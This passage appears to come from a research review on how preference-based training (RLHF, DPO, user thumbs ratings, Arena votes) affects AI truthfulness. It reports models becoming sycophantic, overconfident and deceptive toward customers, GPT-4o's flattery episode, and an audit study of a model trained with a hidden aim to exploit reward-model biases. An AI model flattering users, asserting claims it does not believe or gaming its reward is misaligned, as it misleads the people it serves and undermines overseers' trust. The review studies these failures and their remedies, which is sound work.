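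Once the preference model scored the policy's confidence ratings, the policy learned to give ratings of almost complete certainty, even on a test where it got more than half the answers wrong. Its ratings also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues measured this on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On CommonsenseQA, the score was 0.58 after ordinary PPO but 0.51 after PPO with confidence requests. For Mistral, adding confidence requests raised calibration error on some tests and lowered it on others. A preference model that favours high ratings can therefore make a policy overconfident, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on whether the preference model scores the ratings during training.

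### Internal probabilities

A model's stated confidence may rise while the probabilities it assigns to possible answers stay sensible. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding sycophancy damages these probabilities. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. After 750 steps, Sahoo measured the probabilities the model gave to the options in 1,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and world history.

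Despite the paper's title, calibration hardly changed. The calibration error was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). A control model, fine-tuned on correct answers to trivia questions, had an error of 0.099. Sahoo acknowledges that the effect isn't statistically significant but describes it as a consistent trend towards worse calibration. Sahoo also reports that after a standard statistical correction, the sycophantic model still had a slightly larger error than the control, 0.042 against 0.037. But the untrained model's error after the same correction was larger than either, at 0.060, so the gap is weak evidence that the sycophantic reward did lasting harm to calibration.

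The null result has limits. Training may have changed the policy only slightly, since the original model corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo sampled beforehand, and the main sign of any change is a rise in the training loss. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to hide a modest change, though not a collapse. Finally, the test questions contained no wrong suggestions from a user. The test would therefore miss the loss of truthfulness in a model that learned to give in to users but still assigned the same probabilities when no one was pressing it.

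### Truthfulness at each stage of training

RLHF usually follows supervised fine-tuning, so someone who compares only the finished model with the original may attribute a change to the wrong stage. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested models after every stage. They used three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B. They first gave all four supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies from about 100,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO. The preference model used for PPO predicted 69% of held-out choices correctly.

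The truthfulness test was the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across all models and both methods. This is probably a relative drop (for example, from 40% to 30%), because the paper's other averages are relative. Most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning, before any optimisation against a preference model or comparisons.

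The same method can detect harm from the preference stage, as it did in a test of privacy. When a user gave the models private information and then asked for it back, leaks increased mainly after PPO or DPO.

This doesn't rule out raters as a cause, since they chose the replies that the models learned to imitate. But supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy everything in the preferred reply, including any error that the rejected reply shared, whereas preference training uses only the differences between the two. Li and colleagues observed something like this with toxic language. In their data, 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones were toxic, and toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning, then fell with PPO or DPO. Factual errors could follow the same pattern where raters notice them, though the accuracy figures don't recover enough to undo the loss.

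Li and colleagues also estimated how much each training example contributed to the changes. For the largest Pythia model, a small number of examples seemed to account for much of the truthfulness lost during supervised fine-tuning. Removing them might reduce the loss, but the researchers did not retrain a model to check.

The test may exaggerate the loss. It required the models to repeat the correct option word for word, and the smallest one failed to repeat any option 8% of the time even before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report this failure rate only for the original models. If fine-tuning on chat made the models more likely to reply in their own words, some would have scored lower without becoming less truthful. All four models were also small and old by 2026 standards. The expectation that larger models would follow the same trend is based on earlier work on their general trustworthiness.

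### Claims that no longer follow the facts

*Machine Bullshit* reports a much larger effect in a setting where users could check almost nothing. The policy acted as a shopping assistant. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature, such as support for 5G, and could see only the prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, creating 1,200 scenarios in which it had the feature, 1,200 in which it lacked it, and 1,200 in which the assistant had no information. Another language model then classified what the assistant had told the customer. For Llama 3 8B, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in these shares of scenarios:

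| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Since the three kinds of scenario were equally common, the assistant had good grounds for 73% of its positive claims before training and only 39% after, when a customer could conclude very little from a "yes". The association between what the assistant knew and what it said, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

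The policy seemed to have retained the facts. When the researchers asked it about the same matter in a multiple-choice question, the probabilities it assigned to the answers had changed much less than its claims. They measure this difference with a "bullshit index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An honest mistake gives a low value because the claim matches what the model's probabilities favour, and a consistent lie also gives a low value because the claims reliably oppose them. The index is high only if the claims have little relation to the probabilities. After RLHF, positive claims increased most where the model's own probability was low. These findings make Sahoo's null result easier to understand, because a reward for pleasing answers acts on the model's claims and may leave its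 probabilities nearly unchanged.

The paper also concludes that RLHF increased deception more when the assistant had no information about a feature than when it knew the feature was missing. This is true in percentage points: the rate rose by 64 points in the first case and 56 in the second. But the proportional increase was larger in the second case, where the rate rose almost sixfold, compared with fourfold in the first.

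Some of the same researchers had trained these policies for users' immediate satisfaction in an earlier project. The experiment was also designed to create a conflict between pleasing the customer and telling the truth. The customer hopes to hear about a cheap product with the right feature, and a false claim does not lower the assistant's rating if the customer rates the conversation before finding out. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts deception under these conditions. Little can be inferred from the size of the effect about preference data in which raters can at least search the web. But in many real requests, as in this one, the user cannot check a recommendation until much later.

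### Rewarding persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) optimised some language models to change people's minds. In three experiments, 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, including the optimised ones. One technique used a reward model trained to predict persuasion to pick the most promising of several candidate replies, much as best-of-N does. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

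Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing them on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. When these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to reduce accuracy. The researchers attribute much of the models' persuasive power to the large amount of information they give in a conversation. If so, the errors may be a by-product of giving more information, since a model that makes more claims for one side will run short of true ones.

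Instructions alone produced the same trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy, so a reward isn't needed to create it. The models could already argue persuasively and inaccurately, and the reward selected replies that did. Ordinary raters choose the answer they think is better and don't report whether it changed their minds, so RLHF would select such replies only to the extent that people rate an answer more highly when it persuades them. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers sometimes preferred a well-argued misconception to its correction, which suggests that persuasion can raise ratings.

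### Policies that learn about the preference model

In all of these experiments, a policy could have learned separate habits, such as claiming certainty or saying "yes" to customers, because each one raised its score. It could also have learned the more general aim of doing whatever it predicts a preference model will reward. A developer can test for a known habit and train it away, but a policy with the general aim would then exploit any other preference model bias it had learned about.

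In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model of the second kind. They listed 52 biases that preference models supposedly have, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on documents describing them as established facts. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases in its answers, but held back five. The finished model exploited the held-back biases too. Training had never rewarded those behaviours, so the model must have combined what it had read about preference models with a learned tendency to please them.

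The researchers then gave the model to four teams that did not know how it had been trained and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, like most outsiders who test a commercial model, had no access to the model's internals or training data.

This experiment shows that a language model can acquire such an aim and carry it over to new cases. It doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF produces one, because the researchers created all the conditions for it themselves. They wrote documents describing the biases, made sure the model believed the documents, and rewarded it for acting on dozens of those biases. Ordinary training does none of this deliberately. Some of the same conditions may still arise, since published research on the flaws of preference models can end up in later models' training data, but nobody knows whether that is enough to produce such an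 aim.

To estimate a frequency, researchers would need the opposite design. They would take many policies trained in the usual way and test each for biases that were described in its training data but never rewarded. The sample would have to be fairly large. If ten policies showed none of these biases, the true share with the general aim could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

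## What deployed systems show

Hundreds of millions of people use commercial assistants trained partly on human preferences. Outsiders can rarely run controlled experiments on these systems, because developers change several parts of training at once and seldom publish their rewards or the weights given to them. A product's behaviour can show that approval has diverged from quality, but tracing this to the preference signal usually depends on what the developer discloses.

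### Sycophancy with and without RLHF

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic measured sycophancy in the company's models, using large sets of test questions written by language models. Some questions began with a short biography of the user and then asked for an opinion on politics, philosophy or research on language processing. Larger models were more likely to give the opinion that fitted the biography. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so on more than 90% of the questions about philosophy and language-processing research. The rate was similar however much RLHF the model had received, including none, so RLHF had neither created the behaviour nor removed it.

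Perez and colleagues also tested whether models gave worse answers to users who seemed less able to check them. The user claimed to be either very educated or very uneducated before asking a question from TruthfulQA, and larger models answered the uneducated user less accurately than the educated one. Training with a preference model could cause this if less educated raters had accepted more wrong answers. But the models might have learned it from ordinary text, where people who seem poorly informed may get poorer answers.

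More recent measurements help to explain why RLHF made so little difference in the biography tests. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, although the models mostly gave way to objections only after post-training. The base models also ranked sources in the same order as the models later trained from them. A biography puts the user's likely view into the prompt before the model answers, so it probably tests something close to this deference. Developers therefore can't assume that a model agrees too readily with users because raters taught it to.

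### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a deployed system involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out an update on Friday 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the chatbot was flattering them absurdly. It told one user, who had asked as a joke, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). That New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

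OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. It published two explanations that week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail.

According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened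 its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Changes that look harmless individually can add up to this. In an invented example, a base policy gives a frank answer and a flattering one equally often, the combined reward scores the frank answer 0.3 higher, and three separate changes each move the scores by 0.15 in favour of flattery. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy flatters 5% of the time with none of the changes, 18% with any one, 50% with two and 82% with all three. The frank answer still scores higher after any one change and ties after two, so a developer who checked only which answer scored higher would see no problem until all three were in place.

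How much of the real shift came from the thumbs data is unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training the same model without the new reward. It also didn't disclose what the primary reward signal was, how much weight the thumbs data had, or how often the model was sycophantic before and after. In the newspaper's more definite account, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. That agrees with both of OpenAI's explanations, but it comes from the company's own investigation, so it adds little independent evidence.

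OpenAI's two explanations also differ slightly on the thumbs data. In the first, OpenAI mentions such signals as a normal part of how it teaches models to behave. In the second, it calls the thumbs reward an addition in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in some other way, but it did not explain what changed.

### Why the A/B tests looked good

OpenAI tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and how much people used the product.

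Those reactions come from the same kind of judgement as the new reward. If users tend to like flattery, a policy trained on thumbs data will become more flattering and then collect more thumbs-ups in the A/B test. Success in that test shows that training raised approval, as intended, but the result would look much the same whether the policy had become more useful or only more agreeable. To tell these apart, OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on whether users were pleased, such as how often the model endorsed a planted false belief. OpenAI admitted that its release process had no sycophancy test, although it was researching related problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

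The A/B tests also added some optimisation for user approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. Four employees said that in the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing the version that users like best is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. The selection is weak with only a handful of candidates, but it pushes in the same direction as a reward for approval, and would do so even if OpenAI had left the thumbs data out of training.

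OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, and some said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries heard a somewhat different account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the team had objected to HH as too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts may differ because of what counts as formally flagging a problem. Either way, OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than a few experts' impressions.

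OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The testers, who were experts in how the model should behave, recognised a fault that users in the A/B test had, on average, rewarded. But one success doesn't show how reliable such impressions are. We would also need to know how often the same testers had disliked an update that turned out to be fine.

The public complaints don't prove that most users disliked the update either. People who post about a chatbot are not a random sample of its users, and the newspaper describes the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users. Perhaps the average user still preferred HH, as the A/B tests suggested, while a minority found it intolerable. People may also enjoy a compliment but change their minds after seeing the same compliment given to everybody else's ideas.

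### How users differ from hired raters

A person who rates an answer in ChatGPT usually wrote the question too, so if the question contains a misconception, the rater usually holds it. Hired raters come from a wider group, most of whom may not share the misconception. Their feedback therefore differs from users' feedback even if both are equally careful.

In a hypothetical example, 20% of people hold a certain false belief. They prefer an answer that endorses it 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. Hired raters drawn at random would then choose the endorsing answer in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of comparisons, so a preference model trained on their choices would score the correction higher. Users who state the belief in their own prompts would choose the endorsing answer 80% of the time. If a developer pooled both kinds of comparison, the endorsing answer would be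 chosen in most of them once more than a quarter came from such users. Neither of OpenAI's explanations compares users' ratings with hired raters' choices on the same answers, so OpenAI's case does not test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer.

A thumbs-up also involves no comparison. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers saw a persuasive falsehood next to an explained correction and tended to prefer the correction. A user who sees only the falsehood can't compare the two, and may give a thumbs-up to an answer they would have rejected if they had seen both. Most people press neither button for most answers, so the developer learns only from users who felt strongly enough to react. OpenAI considers the negative reactions informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but an answer that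 gets a thumbs-up may still be faulty.

Timing makes this worse, because users typically rate an answer when they read it, before acting on the advice. The shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* learned to make false claims from ratings given this way. OpenAI's first remedy was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with errors that users eventually discover, but it can't help with those they never notice, and lasting satisfaction isn't evidence that an answer was true. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH, the sycophantic version, also did better on daily return visits, so at least one measure that covers more than a single answer had favoured it too.

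Memory may increase sycophancy. ChatGPT can carry information about a user from one conversation to another, so the model has more of the user's opinions to agree with, including some that aren't in the current prompt. OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Users have some advantages over hired raters. They know what they wanted and their own circumstances, and a programmer who pastes an answer into a project soon learns whether it runs. On questions like that, a user's feedback may contain more information about correctness than a hired rater's quick judgment. But developers can train hired raters, give them written guidelines and remove those who fail hidden questions with known answers, none of which is practical with the public. Thumbs data is likely to be most misleading on personal advice, disputed beliefs and the user's own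 work, where the user has a stake in the answer and no quick way to test it.

### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users try new models before release and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Most of these promises concern how OpenAI checks a finished model. OpenAI also mentioned in its first explanation that it would refine core training techniques and change how it collects and uses feedback, but it gave no details. It didn't say in either explanation that it would stop using thumbs data as a reward.

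OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, released in late March and known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to the newspaper, OpenAI kept GG because going further back would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If GG was already sycophantic, the thumbs reward introduced with HH can explain only the increase in April, and something else must have caused the earlier sycophancy.

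That also limits what we can conclude from the worst cases in the investigation. ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a simulated reality and a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Many of these conversations continued for weeks over the spring and summer, whereas HH was available for only a few days. The cases show how harmful it can be for a model to endorse a false belief, but we can't use them to estimate the effect of the April reward change.

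GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less validating. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. This outside test measured responses to people in distress, which is only loosely related to factual accuracy. In the newspaper's account, OpenAI did not attribute the improvement to a particular change in its preference data.

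Some users complained that the safer model was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an internal announcement from October 2025 in which the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to goals that included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". A developer that reduces unwarranted agreement may therefore lose approval in the short run, which gives it a commercial reason to restore some of that agreement. Separating personality from factual content would ease this conflict if a friendly version could be trained to correct users as often as a candid one. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI gives figures comparing the two personalities' accuracy.

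### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta released Llama 4 in the same month as OpenAI's failed update. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two models it made available, scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. People could not download that version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard, downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena, the site's operator, later tested it.

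LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When the leaderboard controlled for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, so these features account for only part of its success. Neighbouring models often have similar scores, so the difference in votes behind a fall of 30 places may be smaller than it sounds.

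Meta had called the model "experimental" in its name and announcement, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He had also said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have had direct knowledge of the decision.

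Meta's announcement says that it trained the standard Maverick with a light round of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on harder prompts, then a light round of DPO to improve the quality of responses. The announcement does not specify which preference data or rewards Meta used, or how it trained the experimental version differently. We therefore can't tell whether that version learned its style from a preference model fitted to Arena votes, from imitating popular answers, or from instructions. The case shows that a developer can move a model a long way up a ranking based on votes by tuning it to voters' taste. However, none of these accounts compares how often the two versions stated falsehoods, so we don't know whether the tuning made the model less accurate.

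### Selecting models by vote

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. A developer who tests many versions and publishes the best can gain either from luck in the votes or from picking a version that voters really prefer.

The dispute with LMArena is mostly about how much luck raises the score of the best of several privately tested versions. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but describe it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's results depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimates the real effect at about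 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this to vanish as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical versions would score roughly 14 points too high. With an 11-point advantage, a model would win less than 52% of the votes against an otherwise equal opponent.

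For truthfulness, a lasting preference among voters matters more than a lucky score. If voters prefer one private version because it is wordier or more flattering, it will keep its lead as new votes come in. The Decoder quotes LMArena's view that helping models optimise for millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing", which is reasonable for questions of taste. On questions that voters can't check, however, the same selection would favour a version whose errors were more appealing, and more votes would not reveal this.

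Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer gains by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures with different shares of that data, keeping the amount of training the same. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. They also evaluated the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

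| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while accuracy on academic questions stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the extra wins didn't come from the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests. They may not have come from style alone, because Arena users often repeat one another's prompts and a model trained on Arena data may have had practice at similar tasks. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. LMArena objects that the comparison used a language model as the judge and no human votes, which is a fair objection to treating 49.9% as a forecast of the model's success on the site. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it didn't directly test what a preference model trained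 on the same votes would reward.

LMArena, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* and last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that releases a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. This would prevent a repeat of the confusion over Maverick. Developers may still test several private versions, and Arena shares conversations from those tests with them to help improve their models. A company can therefore still tune a model to voters' taste, as long as it releases that model to everyone.

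### Specialist raters in commercial training

Voters and ChatGPT users judge answers on whatever they ask about, and nobody tests what they know. For paid ratings, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have instead hired specialists. A job advertisement shows what kind of knowledge a company wants, but not which answers the specialists rate, how long they have for each, or how much weight their choices carry relative to other rewards.

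NVIDIA has published both its older and its newer preference data, which makes it the easiest developer to study from outside. But between HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 it changed the rating format along with the raters. If a policy trained on the newer data made fewer factual errors, the cause could be the specialist raters, the new format or the different prompts. To isolate the effect of expertise, a developer would have specialists and general raters compare the same answers in the same format, train one policy on each set of choices, and count each policy's factual errors.

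The other rewards would also have to stay fixed. In OpenAI's account of the April update, a primary reward that had discouraged sycophancy lost influence when other reward signals changed. Better ratings from specialists could lose influence in the same way if a developer combined them with a large volume of approval from users who can't check the answers.

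## Experiments with stronger evaluators and checkable rewards

If RLHF rewards false answers because raters miss errors, then raters who catch more errors should produce more truthful policies. Researchers have tried hiring specialists, giving raters help, having them judge after the consequences are clear, and replacing overall preferences with something easier to check. Most of these trials evaluate only the ratings. Few groups have trained a policy on the better ratings and counted its false statements, which costs far more.

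### Specialist raters

HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's newer dataset, allows an indirect test of specialist raters. It covers general requests, science, code and languages other than English, and Wang and colleagues trained a separate preference model on each part. They tested these models on RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness, and on JudgeBench, where a model must pick the correct one of two answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

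| Raters | Comparisons in the dataset | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, wrong answer has the more elaborate style | JudgeBench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Science graduates | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Fluent speakers of other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |

The preference model trained on the science graduates' comparisons was about as good as the one trained on the general raters' comparisons, with roughly a quarter as much data. The graduates may have made better judgements, but the two groups also rated different prompts, which could explain the result. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, where a degree should help, the two models scored almost the same (63.0% and 63.6%).

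The preference model trained on the engineers' choices picked the right answer 94.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, but only 52.2% of the time when the wrong answer did. On JudgeBench's coding questions it scored 54.8%, not much better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas the benchmarks count only correctness. With such instructions, even engineers who can find bugs may train a preference model to favour tidy code.

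The preference model least affected by style was trained on comparisons by multilingual raters, who were hired for their fluency in a language and did not need to know the subject. When the wrong answer was the longer one, this model's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. The accuracy of a model trained on all the English data, including the specialists' comparisons, fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. A different company had recruited the multilingual raters, and their prompts may have been easier, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

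Wang and colleagues also trained policies against both of these preference models. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English preference model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. The English model produced the more successful policy even though length misled it more easily. It may have been better in other ways, or the language models that judged the test may also favour longer answers. The tests measured general helpfulness, and the researchers did not count factual errors, so these results don't show whether specialist raters made the policy more truthful. No one seems to have run the controlled comparison described in the previous section.

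Language models would be a cheaper substitute for specialists if they were accurate enough. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' labels with those agreed by experts on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. The four models without built-in reasoning averaged 64–69% accuracy when they answered directly, and asking them to think step by step lowered all four averages. Letting three models discuss their labels helped, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely gave up a wrong label even when another model had the right one. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. The models were also sorting text into categories, which is easier to score than finding the error in a long explanation.

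Another way to save money is to learn which raters to trust. When most of the simulated raters were reliable, Hosseini and colleagues' method for doing this also produced better policies on four simulated robot-control tasks than a method that trusted all raters equally. It would still fail where most raters make the same mistake.

### Model-written critiques

A developer can keep its human raters and point them towards likely errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to do this for code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a preference model on these rankings and used PPO to train the critic against it. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell a critique that found one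 from a critique that only sounded expert. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse.

The contractors who wrote critiques for comparison with CriticGPT's had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, far longer than most raters in earlier experiments. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs. When the code contained ChatGPT's own errors instead of planted ones, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They saw a description of the known bug while choosing, which should have made them less likely to be swayed by style.

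CriticGPT also reported nonexistent and trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so a bug that CriticGPT missed probably had a good chance of being missing from the final review too.

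McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique found a serious flaw 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters marked such answers down as heavily 6% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the answers the critic flagged. If it flagged half of the answers, raters found serious flaws in 12% of all the answers with its help, and if it flagged a quarter, in 6%. Some raters may also have accepted a critique because they couldn't refute it.

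Nobody trained a policy on the improved ratings. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critiques, but it was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better policy. They add that this assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent ones of its own. According to the theory set out earlier, a critic that raises false alarms at random would mostly slow learning down, but one that always flags a correct but unusual technique as an error would teach the policy to avoid it.

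A preference model can write a critique of a response before scoring it. When Wang and colleagues trained one to do this on all of the HelpSteer3 data, its accuracy on RM-Bench's maths questions was 91.4%, compared with 82.7% for an ordinary preference model. The two were about equally accurate on chat questions (about 74%) and when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style (71.2% and 71.9%). The critique-writing model started from a different base model, which may explain part of the gain in maths. Still, the results are consistent with critiques helping mainly where the model can work out the answer. Writing critiques also took more than 100 times as much computation per score, which the researchers consider impractical for training a policy.

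### Debate before a judge

A single critic can mislead a rater who has no way to check its claims. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate, which ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. In a comparison setup called consultancy, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This resembles the position of a rater who reads one persuasive answer.

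| Help for the judge | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then used best-of-N sampling to make the models more persuasive. With a single adviser, this helped wrong advisers more than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. In debates, it helped the side with the right answer more, and accuracy rose. So optimising for a judge's approval can leave the judge better or worse informed, depending on whether an opponent can reply. Ordinary RLHF is closer to the single-adviser setup, because it trains the model to win approval without an opponent.

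The debaters could also quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Chandna and colleagues' re-run used a similar checker. Many factual questions have no single text to quote from. The original study was also expensive, with more than a thousand hours of paid judging, and the researchers did not train a policy on the verdicts.

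Debate helps less when the judge already has all the information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles with known solutions. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution before the judge decided. Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the false positive rate fell by 7.3–10.0 percentage points, while the judge wrongly rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

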